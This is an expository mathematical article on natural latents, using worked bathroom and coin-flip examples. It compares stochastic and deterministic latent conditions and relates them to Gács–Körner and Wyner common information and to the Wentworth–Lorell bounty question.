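# Constructing approximate shared latent variables from redundant observations

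## Two observations and a latent: the conditions and their errors

A latent variable, or latent, is a quantity that a probabilistic model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes directly. For example, when a bathroom is cold, the mirror tends to fog and the person in front of it tends to get goose pimples, so seeing fog is a reason to expect goose pimples. The latent that explains this link is the room's temperature. Once we know the room is cold, we learn almost nothing more about the person's skin from the mirror. If we don't know the temperature, we can get a fair idea of it from either the mirror or the skin.

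Many pairs of observations share information in this way. The general question is when a single variable accounts for nearly everything two observations have in common and can also be nearly determined from either one alone. If such a variable exists, we also need to know how to construct it and how much error each of these two conditions must allow. John Wentworth and David Lorell developed the theory of such variables, which they call natural latents. Two agents can make identical predictions while using quite different internal concepts, and Wentworth and Lorell wanted conditions under which one agent's concepts must carry over to the other (*Natural Latents*, 2025).

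### Information in bits

As a numerical example, let X be the mirror, foggy or clear, and Y the skin, pimpled or smooth. The room is cold half the time and warm half the time. The mirror gives the wrong sign one time in twenty, by staying clear in the cold or fogging in the warmth. The skin is wrong equally often, independently of the mirror. The probability of a mismatch, where one sign indicates cold and the other warmth, is therefore 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095.

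The theory needs five quantities:

- Entropy, H(X) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x), is the average number of bits it takes to specify X. The mirror is foggy half the time, so H(X) = 1 bit. A variable with two values of probability p and 1 − p has entropy h(p), the binary entropy function; h(0.05), for instance, is 0.286 bits.
- Conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the average uncertainty about X that remains after one sees Y. Seeing the skin leaves h(0.095) = 0.453 bits of uncertainty about the mirror.
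- Mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), is the amount by which seeing Y reduces the uncertainty about X. Here it is 1 − 0.453 = 0.547 bits. It comes out the same with X and Y swapped, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent.
- Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z), is the information that X and Y still share for someone who knows Z. Toss two fair coins and let Z record whether they match. The coins share nothing by themselves, but given Z each coin gives away the other, so I(X;Y) = 0 and I(X;Y|Z) = 1 bit. Conditioning can create a dependence as well as remove one.
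- The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x)/Q(x)], is the price in bits per observation of using the model Q when the true distribution is P. Treating a coin that lands heads 90% of the time as fair costs 0.531 bits per flip. Treating a fair coin as one that lands heads 90% of the time costs 0.737, so the order of the arguments matters.

### Mediation and redundancy

The world determines how often each pair (x, y) occurs. Mathematically, a latent Λ is just a conditional distribution P(Λ|X,Y), which gives the probability of each value of Λ for each pair of observations. In the temperature example, the probability of cold is 0.997 when the mirror is foggy and the skin is pimpled, and 0.5 when the two signs conflict. The mathematics is the same whether Λ is a physical quantity in the room or a variable somebody made up.

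The first condition on a natural latent is mediation: X and Y are independent given Λ, or

P(X,Y|Λ) = P(X|Λ) P(Y|Λ).

The usual example, which Wentworth and Lorell also give, is a die of unknown bias. Early rolls help predict later ones only because they give information about the bias, so they don't help someone who already knows it.

The second condition is redundancy. In its exact form, either observation alone supports the same beliefs about Λ as both together:

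P(Λ|X,Y) = P(Λ|X) = P(Λ|Y).

The temperature fails exact redundancy even though the mirror and skin are each right 95% of the time, because a person who checks both and finds that they match is 99.7% sure of the temperature. The colour of a bicycle in a photograph comes closer, since almost any small patch of the bicycle's frame shows the colour and a second patch adds little. Wentworth and Lorell use a gas at thermal equilibrium as an example that meets both conditions. Two well-separated chunks of the gas have the same temperature, which an observer could find from either one. Given that temperature, the detailed state of one chunk gives no information about the other.

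Outside physics the conditions rarely hold to such precision. *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, an earlier explanatory post, describes two random samples of a thousand or more dogs each, with the general statistical properties of dogs as the latent. Either sample gives a decent estimate of those properties, though not an exact one, and the dogs in different samples might not be exactly independent given a summary of them. What one needs, then, is a measure of how badly each condition fails:

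- the mediation error, I(X;Y|Λ), is the information X and Y still share given Λ;
- the redundancy errors, I(Λ;X|Y) and I(Λ;Y|X), are what one observation adds about Λ for someone who has already seen the other.

Let X be the mirror, Y the skin and Λ the temperature (cold or warm). The mediation error is zero because the mirror's and the skin's errors are independent. The first redundancy error is H(X|Y) − H(X|Y,Λ). Seeing the skin leaves 0.453 bits of uncertainty about the mirror, and also learning the temperature reduces this to h(0.05) = 0.286 bits, so the error is 0.167 bits. The second redundancy error is the same by symmetry, and the total error of the temperature is 0.333 bits.

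### Why a KL divergence becomes a conditional mutual information

Much of the literature on natural latents writes its conditions as Bayes nets, diagrams whose arrows represent a factorization of a joint distribution. *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* sets out the convention that a distribution satisfies a diagram to within ε bits when its KL divergence from the factored form is at most ε. These KL divergences are the same numbers as the errors above.

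For mediation the diagram has one arrow from Λ to X and one from Λ to Y, which stands for the factored form P(Λ) P(X|Λ) P(Y|Λ). The true distribution is P(Λ) P(X,Y|Λ). In the ratio of the two, P(Λ) cancels, and the divergence is

Σ P(λ) Σ P(x,y|λ) log₂ [ P(x,y|λ) / (P(x|λ) P(y|λ)) ],

where the outer sum runs over the values λ and the inner one over the pairs (x, y). Dividing P(x,y|λ) by P(y|λ) gives P(x|y,λ), so the inner sum is the uncertainty about X among the cases with Λ = λ, minus the uncertainty that remains there after one also sees Y. That is the mutual information of X and Y within those cases. The outer sum averages it over λ, and the result is I(X;Y|Λ).

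Redundancy works the same way. The diagram is now a chain from X through Y to Λ, which factors as P(X,Y) P(Λ|Y). P(X,Y) cancels, leaving the average of log₂ [P(λ|x,y) / P(λ|y)], which is H(Λ|Y) − H(Λ|X,Y), or I(Λ;X|Y). In the bathroom example, the 0.167 bits are the average increase in log loss when you forecast the temperature from the skin alone instead of from both the skin and the mirror.

### Stochastic and deterministic latents

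A latent with small mediation and redundancy errors is a stochastic natural latent. The definition has a loophole. Suppose a thermometer in the bathroom has sixteen equally likely readings, eight on the cold side and eight on the warm side, and that mirror and skin respond only to the side. The full reading is then the old latent Λ (cold or warm) together with a second variable N, the position within the side, which carries 3 bits of detail and is independent of everything else. By the chain rule for mutual information,

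I(Λ,N; X|Y) = I(Λ;X|Y) + I(N; X|Y,Λ),

and the last term is zero because N says nothing about the mirror. The other redundancy error stays the same for the same reason. So does the mediation error, since knowing N changes nothing about how X and Y depend on each other. The sixteen-valued reading therefore scores 0.333 bits, exactly as well as "cold or warm", although nobody could tell one cold reading from another by looking at a foggy mirror. One could append a thousand coin flips to the latent and the score would still not move.

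The conditions for a deterministic natural latent are stricter. They keep the mediation error but replace the redundancy errors with the deterministic redundancy errors H(Λ|X) and H(Λ|Y), the uncertainty about Λ that remains after one observation. Adding irrelevant detail N to the latent increases each of these two errors by the full entropy of N, since H(Λ,N|X) = H(Λ|X) + H(N) and the same holds for Y. The sixteen readings therefore raise each one from 0.286 bits to 3.286. Wentworth and Lorell use this stricter form of redundancy in their 2025 paper, where "natural latent" without further qualification means the deterministic kind.

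These errors are also KL divergences, as *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* explains. Consider a diagram with arrows from X to Λ and from X to a second copy of Λ. In this diagram the two copies are independent given X, which is possible only if X determines Λ. In the true distribution the copies are always equal, so the outcome (x, λ, λ) has probability P(x) P(λ|x). The diagram's factorization gives it probability P(x) P(λ|x)². The ratio is 1/P(λ|x), and the average of its logarithm, which is the KL divergence, is H(Λ|X).

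Work outside natural latents uses the same measures. *Approximate Implication for PGMs*, a paper on probabilistic graphical models, also quantifies how far an independence fails by its conditional mutual information and how far a determination fails by its conditional entropy.

If H(Λ|X) is small, Λ can usually be guessed correctly from X. By a standard inequality, the best guess is wrong with probability at most H(Λ|X)/2, with entropy measured in bits. The converse is false. A latent that takes one fixed value 99% of the time and is otherwise a string of a thousand random bits is easy to guess, but its entropy is about ten bits because the rare case contributes 1% of a thousand bits.

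Any good deterministic latent is also a good stochastic one. Since

I(Λ;X|Y) = H(Λ|Y) − H(Λ|X,Y),

the redundancy error can never exceed H(Λ|Y), and the same goes for the other pair. The identity also gives the exact size of the gap. On both sides the deterministic error is larger by H(Λ|X,Y), the uncertainty about Λ that remains when one has seen everything, so the two totals differ by 2H(Λ|X,Y). For a latent Γ that is a function of the pair (X,Y) this uncertainty is zero, and its deterministic and stochastic errors are the same numbers. All of the difference between the two kinds of latent comes from randomness that neither observation, nor both together, can settle.

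Getting from a good stochastic latent to a good deterministic one is harder than the reverse. Merging the cold readings into one value and the warm readings into another (coarse-graining) removes the 3 bits of detail without increasing the errors. But some randomness remains, because the room is equally likely to be cold or warm when the mirror is foggy and the skin is smooth. Only merging cold and warm into a single value would remove this randomness. The errors for "cold or warm" total 0.573 bits under the deterministic conditions and 0.333 bits under the stochastic ones.

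### The latents that every distribution has

Some latents exist for any X and Y, and they are the baselines that a serious construction has to beat. The constant latent has only one value, so both deterministic redundancy errors are zero, but it accounts for none of the dependence between X and Y, so its mediation error is all of I(X;Y). A copy latent equals one of the observations. If Λ = X, then X determines Λ, and X and Y are independent given Λ, so the only remaining error is H(Λ|Y) = H(X|Y). Similarly, if Λ = Y, the only remaining error is H(Y|X).

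For the bathroom, the errors in bits are as follows.

| Latent | Mediation error | Redundancy errors | Deterministic redundancy errors | Stochastic total | Deterministic total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold or warm | 0 | 0.167 and 0.167 | 0.286 and 0.286 | 0.333 | 0.573 |
| Sixteen readings | 0 | 0.167 and 0.167 | 3.286 and 3.286 | 0.333 | 6.573 |
| Constant | 0.547 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0.547 | 0.547 |
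| Copy of the mirror | 0 | 0.453 and 0 | 0.453 and 0 | 0.453 | 0.453 |

By the deterministic standard the temperature, which actually produced the data, comes out behind a copy of the mirror and even behind a constant.

Whoever picks the best of the three trivial latents gets a guarantee that holds for every distribution: the best deterministic total error is at most

min{ I(X;Y), H(X|Y), H(Y|X) }.

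In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen derive this bound and point out when to use each latent. A copy works well when X and Y are strongly correlated, and the constant works well when they are close to independent. The bound can be larger between these extremes, but it is never more than half of H(X), because it is the smaller of I(X;Y) and H(X|Y), which add up to H(X). For two-valued observations, the bound is therefore at most half a bit.

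The same post considers arbitrary functions Γ of the pair. Their deterministic redundancy errors H(Γ|X) and H(Γ|Y) are at most H(Y|X) and H(X|Y) respectively, because X and Y together determine Γ. The post also bounds their mediation error by I(X;Y), but this doesn't hold in general. If X and Y are independent fair coin flips and Γ records whether they match, I(X;Y) is zero but the mediation error is one bit.

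The bound holds for any joint distribution of X and Y, so a latent that only attains it is no evidence of common structure. A construction becomes interesting when its error is below the bound, and the gap can be arbitrarily large. In an example from a commenter on Harwood and Gillen's post, X and Y are each strings of 2k random bits, with the first k bits the same in both strings and the remaining bits independent. The shared half is an exact deterministic latent with zero total error, because either string determines it and the strings are independent given it. I(X;Y), H(X|Y) and H(Y|X) are all k bits, so when k = 1,000 the trivial latents each have an error of 1,000 bits.

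The example also ruled out a result that Harwood and Gillen had hoped to prove, that every stochastic latent has a total error of at least some fixed fraction of the minimum in the bound. The trivial latents would then always have been good enough, up to a constant factor. For the bitstrings, the best stochastic error is zero and the minimum is k, so no such fraction exists. Any general method has to find the shared half of the strings when there is one.

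### Adding the errors or taking the largest

Comparing two latents requires combining each one's three errors into a single number. Harwood and Gillen add the errors. Other statements of the problem require each error to be at most ε, which amounts to using the largest error. Since no error is negative, the sum lies between the largest error and three times the largest.

Whether one adds the errors or takes the largest can change a comparison noticeably. A trivial latent has at most one nonzero error, so its score is the same either way, but the temperature has two equal stochastic errors, so its largest error is half its total. The mirror copy's deterministic score is 1.36 times the temperature's stochastic score if one adds the errors, and 2.72 times if one takes the largest.

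Comparing latents by largest error instead of total error doesn't change whether a fixed factor exists. Let C be the comparison constant, the smallest number such that the best deterministic total error is never more than C times the best stochastic total. Suppose C is finite, and take a latent whose largest stochastic error is ε. Its total is at most 3ε, so some deterministic latent has a total of at most 3Cε, and that latent's largest error is no bigger than its total. A factor of C for totals therefore gives a factor of at most 3C for largest errors. By the same argument in reverse, a factor for largest errors gives a factor at most three times as large for totals.

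### The bounty question

In April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that good stochastic latents guarantee good deterministic ones. The proof had to show that if some latent for X and Y has all three stochastic errors within ε, then another latent has all three deterministic errors within roughly ε, though they would have accepted 2ε or 3ε. The bound had to shrink to zero along with ε and hold for large errors as well as in the limit of small ones. A sufficiently damaging counterexample could have earned part of the money.

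They wanted the result because deterministic latents are easier to reason about, while stochastic latents are more general. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* shows that any two good deterministic latents for the same observations nearly determine each other. If the conjecture is true, one can work with deterministic latents throughout without losing any case that matters.

This resembles in form what *Approximate Implication for PGMs* calls an approximate implication, an inequality in which the failure of a conclusion is at most some factor times the summed failures of its premises. But the conclusion there is about variables that are already given, whereas the deterministic latent is a new variable that somebody has to find or at least prove exists. The original Λ may be of limited help in the search. In the bathroom example, merging its values gives 0.547 bits at best, while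 a copy of the mirror gives 0.453. *Redux* (Lorell 2026), published sixteen months after the bounty, gives a computer-checked proof that the answer to the question is yes, up to a constant factor.

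## Distributions that split into separate blocks

The bounty question is easy to answer when a latent has no errors, because only one kind of joint distribution allows such a latent. In the example below, each observation has four possible values, and each cell gives the probability of one pair of values.

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | y₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| x₂ | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |
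| x₃ | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| x₄ | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The nonzero cells form two blocks, each with a total probability of 0.5. Let B be the label of the block that contains the pair. Seeing x₁ or x₂ is enough to know that the pair is in the first block, and so is seeing y₁ or y₂, so H(B|X) and H(B|Y) are both zero. The mediation error is also zero, because X and Y are independent inside each block. Within the first block, x₁ and y₁ each have probability 0.4, and the pair has probability 0.08/0.5 = 0.16 = 0.4 × 0.4. The other cells pass the same check.

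B is therefore an exact deterministic latent. The trivial latents have much larger errors: 1 bit for the constant, 0.846 bits for a copy of X and 0.985 bits for a copy of Y.

### Finding the blocks

Shuffling the rows and columns of this table would make the blocks hard to see. We can still find them by drawing a dot for every value of X and every value of Y, and a line between x and y whenever the two can occur together. The blocks are the connected components of this graph, which are the groups of dots that can be reached from each other along lines. Lines lead from x₁ to y₁ and y₂, from those to x₂, and no further, so these four values form one block. *Assisted Common Information with an Application to Secure Two-Party Sampling* (Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran, 2012) calls this graph the characteristic bipartite graph.

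Every distribution has such components, and either observation determines which component the pair is in, so the block label B has zero deterministic redundancy errors for any X and Y. Its mediation error can still be positive, and *A short proof of the Gács-Körner theorem* (Csirmaz, 2023) separates two ways this can happen. First, a block can have a hole. If x₁ and y₁ never occurred together but the other three cells of the first block stayed positive, the block would still be connected, but seeing x₁ would rule out y₁. Second, all the cells of a block can be positive but in the wrong proportions. This happens in the bathroom example, where all four combinations of mirror and skin occur, so there is only one component, B is constant, and the mediation error is the full 0.547 bits.

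The bitstrings from the comment on Harwood and Gillen's post, which share only their first k bits, are a large example of the exact case. Each of the 2^k possible prefixes gives a block of 2^k by 2^k equally likely pairs. With k = 1, this is a four-by-four table like the one above, with 1/8 in each nonzero cell. The prefix is the block label, so the component procedure finds it at every k, while each trivial latent has an error of k bits.

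### Why every exact latent contains the block label

Suppose that some latent Λ, which may be random, has zero redundancy errors. Then for every pair (x, y) that can occur,

P(λ|x) = P(λ|x,y) = P(λ|y).

Two values joined by a line therefore lead to the same beliefs about Λ. So do any two values joined by a path, so the beliefs are constant on each component. This makes Λ independent of (X,Y) given the component B.

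It remains to compare mediation errors. Because X determines B, adding B to X changes nothing, and the chain rule gives

I(X;Y|Λ) = I(X,B;Y|Λ) = I(B;Y|Λ) + I(X;Y|Λ,B) = H(B|Λ) + I(X;Y|B).

The last step holds because Y determines B and Λ is irrelevant to the pair once B is known. If Λ also has zero mediation error, both terms on the right must be zero. The second term is the mediation error of B, so B is an exact deterministic latent. This is essentially the proof in Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran's appendix.

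Since H(B|Λ) = 0, Λ determines the block. Anything else in Λ is noise that carries no further information about X or Y, so every exact latent is the block label, possibly with noise added. Removing the noise from an exact stochastic latent gives a deterministic one.

### The double Markov lemma and the intersection property

Information theorists call half of this argument the double Markov lemma. If Λ is independent of Y given X, and independent of X given Y, then there is a label J that is both a function of X and a function of Y, such that Λ is independent of (X,Y) given J. The two premises are the two exact redundancy conditions. The lemma is a standard tool for proving that Gaussian distributions are optimal for some problem, and *Double Markovity for quantum systems* (Hayashi and Zhao, 2026) extends it to quantum states.

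Their proof of the classical version groups values of X that give the same conditional distribution for Λ, does the same for Y, and matches up the groups, without using a graph. *Sufficient Algebras for Conditional Double Markovity* (Hayashi and Zhao, 2026) points out that the resulting label can be coarser than the one the components give. For example, if Λ is a coin flip independent of X and Y, every value gives the same distribution for Λ, so J is constant, even for the table above. The two labels agree if the mediation error is also zero, because Λ then determines the block.

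The lemma is closely related to the intersection property, a rule for conditional independence that has the same premises but a stronger conclusion, that Λ is independent of (X,Y). The rule is valid if every combination of values has positive probability, because then P(λ|x) = P(λ|y) for all x and y, so no observation changes the beliefs about Λ. The rule can fail when the table contains zeros. In the four-by-four example with Λ = B, both premises hold, but Λ is a function of X and therefore not independent of it.

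The distribution splits into separate blocks only if the graph is disconnected, and a table with some zeros can still have a connected graph. If there is only one component, any latent with zero redundancy errors carries no information about the observations, so its mediation error equals I(X;Y).

### Gács and Körner's common information

The same block label had already appeared as the answer to a question about communication in *Common information is far less than mutual information* (Gács and Körner, 1973). Two observers see a long sequence of independent draws of (X, Y), one seeing only the X values and the other only the Y values. Without communicating, each computes a result from their own sequence, and the two results must agree with high probability. The common information is the largest number of bits per draw that the agreed result can contain.

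Naming the block of every draw gives the observers H(B) bits per draw. One might expect them to do better by using long sequences cleverly and accepting a small chance of disagreement, but Gács and Körner proved that they can't. Ahlswede and Körner (2006), in *On Common Information and Related Characteristics of Correlated Information Sources*, a manuscript from 1974 that appeared in print much later, observe that this quantity depends only on which cells of the table are zero. In terms of latents, it is

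H(B) = I(X;Y) − I(X;Y|B),

the mutual information minus the smallest mediation error of any latent with zero redundancy errors. For the four-by-four table this is 1 bit, all of the mutual information. For the bathroom it is zero, and it would still be zero if the mirror and skin were each right 99.99% of the time.

In 1975 Hans Witsenhausen sharpened the result in *On Sequences of Pairs of Dependent Random Variables*. His argument uses the maximal correlation, which is the largest correlation between any function of X and any function of Y. It is the same for a long sequence of independent draws as for a single draw, and it is below 1 whenever the table has a single component. In the bathroom example it is 1 − 2 × 0.095 = 0.81. Suppose one person keeps a record of the mirror and another a record of the skin, and each must produce one fair bit. If we write the bits as +1 and −1, their correlation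 is at most 0.81, so the two people disagree with probability at least (1 − 0.81)/2 = 0.095. They can reach this minimum by each using the sign from a single morning, so longer records can't reduce their disagreement.

### Wyner's common information

Wyner (1975), in *The common information of two dependent random variables*, required zero mediation error and asked how much information the latent must then carry about the observations. His common information is the minimum of I(X,Y;Λ) over all latents Λ that make X and Y conditionally independent given Λ. One of his two coding theorems shows that this minimum is the smallest rate at which two separate machines must receive shared random bits to generate a good imitation of the pair (X, Y), with one machine producing X and the other Y.

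Wyner's quantity is never less than the mutual information. The excess is the smallest sum of redundancy errors that a latent with zero mediation error can have, because for such a latent

I(X,Y;Λ) = I(X;Y) + I(Λ;X|Y) + I(Λ;Y|X).

The bathroom makes a good test. For two fair bits that differ with probability α, a blog post called *Bounds between common information and mutual information* (2013) quotes Wyner's formula:

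1 + h(α) − 2h(½(1 − √(1 − 2α))).

With α = 0.095 the square root is 0.9, so the last term is 2h(0.05) and the total is 0.880 bits. This exceeds the mutual information by 0.333 bits, which equals the temperature's total stochastic error. No latent that fully explains the dependence between mirror and skin can have a smaller total stochastic error.

The blog post also notes that the ratio of Wyner's quantity to the mutual information grows without limit as α approaches one half. When two observations are only weakly related, requiring zero mediation error therefore makes the redundancy errors many times larger than the dependence the latent was supposed to explain, so the constant latent is better.

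Ahlswede and Körner objected to calling Wyner's quantity common information, because it can exceed the mutual information between the two variables. They preferred "indecomposable entropy", and they thought it meaningless to ask which notion is the right one, because each depends on who can send messages to whom. They also proved that Wyner's quantity equals the mutual information exactly when Gács and Körner's does. This happens when X and Y are independent inside each block, that is, when an exact latent exists. For the bitstrings, all three quantities are k bits.

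### The region of tension

Gács and Körner allow only zero redundancy errors and Wyner allows only zero mediation error. Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran study everything in between. For each latent they record the triple

(I(Λ;Y|X), I(Λ;X|Y), I(X;Y|Λ)),

and they define the region of tension as the set of all such triples, together with every triple that is at least as large in each coordinate. This is precisely the set of achievable stochastic errors, including errors that are larger than necessary. The best stochastic total error is the smallest sum of coordinates anywhere in the region.

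The errors also have a practical meaning if Gács and Körner's two observers have a helper who sees both sequences and can send each observer a separate message. Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran prove that the two redundancy errors are message rates that let the observers agree on a common string, and that the mediation error is the dependence per draw that remains afterwards. In the bathroom example, sending each observer 0.167 bits per day is enough to remove the dependence.

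The region was developed for a problem in cryptography, in which two people want to generate a correlated pair, one value each, so that neither learns more about the other's value than their own value reveals. If an exact latent exists, one person can draw it and send it to the other, and each then privately draws their own value given the latent. Otherwise they need some correlated data to start from, and the shape of the region limits how many pairs they can generate from that data.

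Several properties of the region bear on the comparison of stochastic and deterministic latents:

- The region contains the origin exactly when an exact deterministic latent exists.
- Its boundary belongs to it, so a best stochastic latent always exists. A latent needs at most |X||Y| + 2 values, where |X| and |Y| are the numbers of values of the observations. That makes six for the bathroom.
- If two of the three errors must be exactly zero, the smallest possible third error is the same for stochastic and deterministic latents. Randomness can help only when at least two errors are positive.
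- The region is convex. To get errors halfway between those of two latents, flip a coin to choose between them and record the coin along with the chosen latent.

Because of convexity, scoring latents by their largest error can favor a random mixture of trivial latents over one that captures real structure. In the bathroom example, one such mixture uses the constant latent 29% of the time, a copy of the mirror 35% of the time, and a copy of the skin 35% of the time, and includes a record of which was used. Each trivial latent has one nonzero error, a different one in each case, so the mixture's three stochastic errors are all 0.160 bits. That is slightly better than the real temperature's largest error of 0.167 bits, although the mixture captures no structure. Its total error is worse, at 0.480 bits against the temperature's 0.333. The mixture also loses its advantage under the deterministic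 standard, because the recorded choice adds about 1.6 bits to each redundancy error.

Csirmaz's proof contains something that Harwood and Gillen had looked for without success, a lower bound on the stochastic total. He uses an inequality that Makarychev and colleagues published in 2002. For any two further variables U and V, every latent has a total stochastic error of at least

I(X;Y) − I(X;Y|U) − I(X;Y|V) − I(U;V).

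A single good choice of U and V thus limits every latent. With U = X and V = Y, the expression is zero. Csirmaz changes this choice slightly by occasionally replacing one particular value of X and one of Y, and shows that the expression becomes positive unless the table consists of blocks within which X and Y are independent. The bound is enough for his theorem but can be very weak. In the bathroom example, the best choice of this form rules out only totals below about 0.004 bits.

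### A small probability in an empty cell

If x₂ and y₃ in the four-by-four table occur together one time in a thousand, with all the other probabilities scaled down by 0.1%, the graph gains an edge between its two components. The graph is then connected, so Gács and Körner's common information falls from 1 bit to zero. It would also fall to zero if the new probability were one in a trillion.

The old label Γ, which indicates whether X is in {x₁, x₂} or {x₃, x₄}, is still almost as good as before. X determines Γ exactly. Given Y, Γ is uncertain only when Y = y₃, and even then the odds are about 250 to 1 in favour of the second block, so H(Γ|Y) is 0.0094 bits. The mediation error is 0.0007 bits, because within the first block the rare value y₃ now implies that X = x₂. The total error is about 0.010 bits, while every trivial latent still has an error of more than 0.8 bits.

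Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran use a similar table to show why they prefer the region to a single number. A small change in the probabilities changes the region only slightly. If two distributions differ by at most δ in total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability they give to any event), then each error changes by at most 2h(δ) + δ log₂ max(|X|,|Y|). For the change above, this bound is 0.025 bits, somewhat more than the label's actual loss.

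Real observations nearly always have such stray probabilities. A sensor can misread any value as any other, and a person can get goose pimples in a warm room, so no cell of the table is exactly zero. In a theory limited to exact latents, most pairs of observations would have nothing in common, however closely related they were.

The continuity of the region gives a weak answer to the bounty question. If the numbers of values of X and Y are fixed, a small enough stochastic error guarantees a small deterministic one. Suppose instead that there were a sequence of tables of this fixed size whose best stochastic error went to zero while the best deterministic error stayed above some positive level. A subsequence would converge to a limit table, and by continuity the limit's region would contain the origin. The limit would therefore have an exact block label, and its deterministic errors would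 go to zero along the subsequence, which is a contradiction.

This argument doesn't show how small, though, and the guarantee could get worse as the tables grow. The bounty required one factor that works for every size. Size matters for coin flips, for example, because if X and Y are the numbers of heads in two runs of n flips, the table has (n + 1)² cells, and none of them is zero if the coin can land either way.

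## Two flips of a coin of unknown bias

The smallest coin-flip table has one flip for each observation. There are two coins, one that lands heads with probability k and one with probability 1 − k, where k is less than one half. Somebody picks one at random and flips it twice. X is the first flip, Y is the second, and Λ is the identity of the coin.

Each flip is fair by itself, because its chance of heads is ½k + ½(1 − k) = ½. Both coins give heads then tails with probability k(1 − k), and tails then heads with the same probability, so the flips disagree with probability

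q = 2k(1 − k).

The table therefore has (1 − q)/2 in each of the two matching cells and q/2 in each of the other two. The bathroom example is the case k = 0.05, with the temperature as the coin.

Information theorists call this pair a doubly symmetric binary source. Any two fair bits that disagree with probability q < ½ could have come from such a coin, with k = ½(1 − √(1 − 2q)). Yu and Tan (2022), in *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions*, describe this source as one of two notable cases where Wyner's common information is easy to evaluate. They also note that the coin's identity is the latent that attains Wyner's minimum.

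### The errors in closed form

The bathroom calculation applies here with k and q in place of 0.05 and 0.095. The coin's identity has no mediation error, each of its redundancy errors is h(q) − h(k), and each of its deterministic redundancy errors is h(k).

The constant latent has a total error of I(X;Y) = 1 − h(q), and a copy of either flip has a total error of h(q). These formulas and the figures in the table come directly from the definitions, not from a published source.

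| k | q | Coin's identity, stochastic total | Coin's identity, deterministic total | Constant | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.119 | 0.162 | 0.860 | 0.140 |
| 0.03 | 0.058 | 0.252 | 0.389 | 0.680 | 0.320 |
| 0.05 | 0.095 | 0.333 | 0.573 | 0.547 | 0.453 |
| 0.0584 | 0.110 | 0.358 | 0.642 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.08 | 0.147 | 0.401 | 0.804 | 0.397 | 0.603 |
| 0.10 | 0.180 | 0.422 | 0.938 | 0.320 | 0.680 |
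| 0.15 | 0.255 | 0.419 | 1.220 | 0.181 | 0.819 |
| 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.286 | 1.623 | 0.046 | 0.954 |

Under the deterministic standard, a copy does better than the coin's identity at every k. A flip is "wrong" if it lands on the coin's less likely side. The flips differ if and only if exactly one is wrong. Whether they differ is therefore a function of two independent events, each with entropy h(k), so its entropy h(q) is at most 2h(k).

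A comment on *Redux*, written by the AI model Claude Opus 5 at a reader's request, gives a short proof that no other function of the two flips does better than both the copy and the constant. The four cells of the table can be drawn as the corners of a square, with an edge between any two cells that share a row or a column. If a function Γ gives different values to the two cells on an edge, anyone who sees only that row or column is unsure of Γ, which adds h(q)/2 bits to the redundancy errors. The four edges form a closed loop, so any function that isn't constant takes different values across at least two of them. Its redundancy errors therefore total at least h(q), and a copy attains exactly that with no mediation error.

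The smallest error for a function of the flips is therefore the smaller of h(q) and 1 − h(q). The two are equal when h(q) = ½, which gives q ≈ 0.110 and k ≈ 0.058. The best function is a copy when k is below that value and the constant when k is above it.

### The switch near 0.08

A commenter on the bounty post, who used the two-flip coin as the simplest test case, said that the best latent switches from the coin's identity to the constant at a different point, around k = 0.08, and that its total error then stays below twice the stochastic total. The commenter gave no calculation, but the closed forms suggest where the number came from.

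The value appears to be the point where the stochastic totals of those two latents are equal, since 2[h(q) − h(k)] = 1 − h(q) at k ≈ 0.0793. Their deterministic totals are equal at k ≈ 0.048, where 2h(k) = 1 − h(q).

Another possible explanation is that the comparison used each latent's largest error, which is how the bounty post scored latents. By that measure, the deterministic scores of the coin's identity and the constant are h(k) and 1 − h(q). These are equal at k ≈ 0.0794, almost the same place, because h(k) there happens to be very close to 0.4 and h(q) to 0.6. A copy's largest error is h(q), which is more than h(k), so the coin's identity does beat a copy by this measure. If this explanation is correct, 0.08 was right for these three latents.

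The choice affects the factor. Keeping the coin's identity until k = 0.079 gives a deterministic total of about 0.80 just before the switch, twice the coin's stochastic total of 0.40. Using a copy and switching at k = 0.058 keeps the deterministic total from exceeding 0.50. The coin's stochastic total at that point is 0.358, so the ratio is only 1.40. However, the coin's identity is not the best stochastic latent, so this lower ratio is not encouraging evidence for the bounty question.

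### A better latent than the coin

Harwood and Gillen searched for the best latents numerically. They described the table by four probabilities and a two-valued latent by four more, which give the chance that the latent takes its first value in each cell. They couldn't find the general optimum analytically with Mathematica, so they restricted the table to fair flips, which leaves a single parameter for the strength of the correlation.

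The numerical solutions followed two patterns. When the flips were weakly correlated, the best latent had probability ½ in every cell, which makes it pure noise and equivalent to the constant. When the flips were more strongly correlated, the best latent had probability ½ in the two cells where they disagree and probabilities adding to 1 in the two cells where they match, which left only one number to optimize.

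We can produce every latent of this second form by picking one of the two flips at random and reporting how it landed, without identifying the flip, but giving the wrong answer with probability r. If the flips match, the report is right with probability 1 − r, and if they differ, it is heads or tails with equal probability.

The coin's identity has the same form, with r = k²/(k² + (1 − k)²). At the switch, k = 0.0584, this formula gives r = 0.4%, but the best r there is 5.1%, as the errors in bits show.

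| Latent at k = 0.0584 | Mediation error | Each redundancy error | Stochastic total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flip, recorded which | 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| Random flip, not recorded (r = 0) | 0.005 | 0.197 | 0.399 |
| Coin's identity (r = 0.4%) | 0 | 0.179 | 0.358 |
| Best latent (r = 5.1%) | 0.072 | 0.102 | 0.275 |

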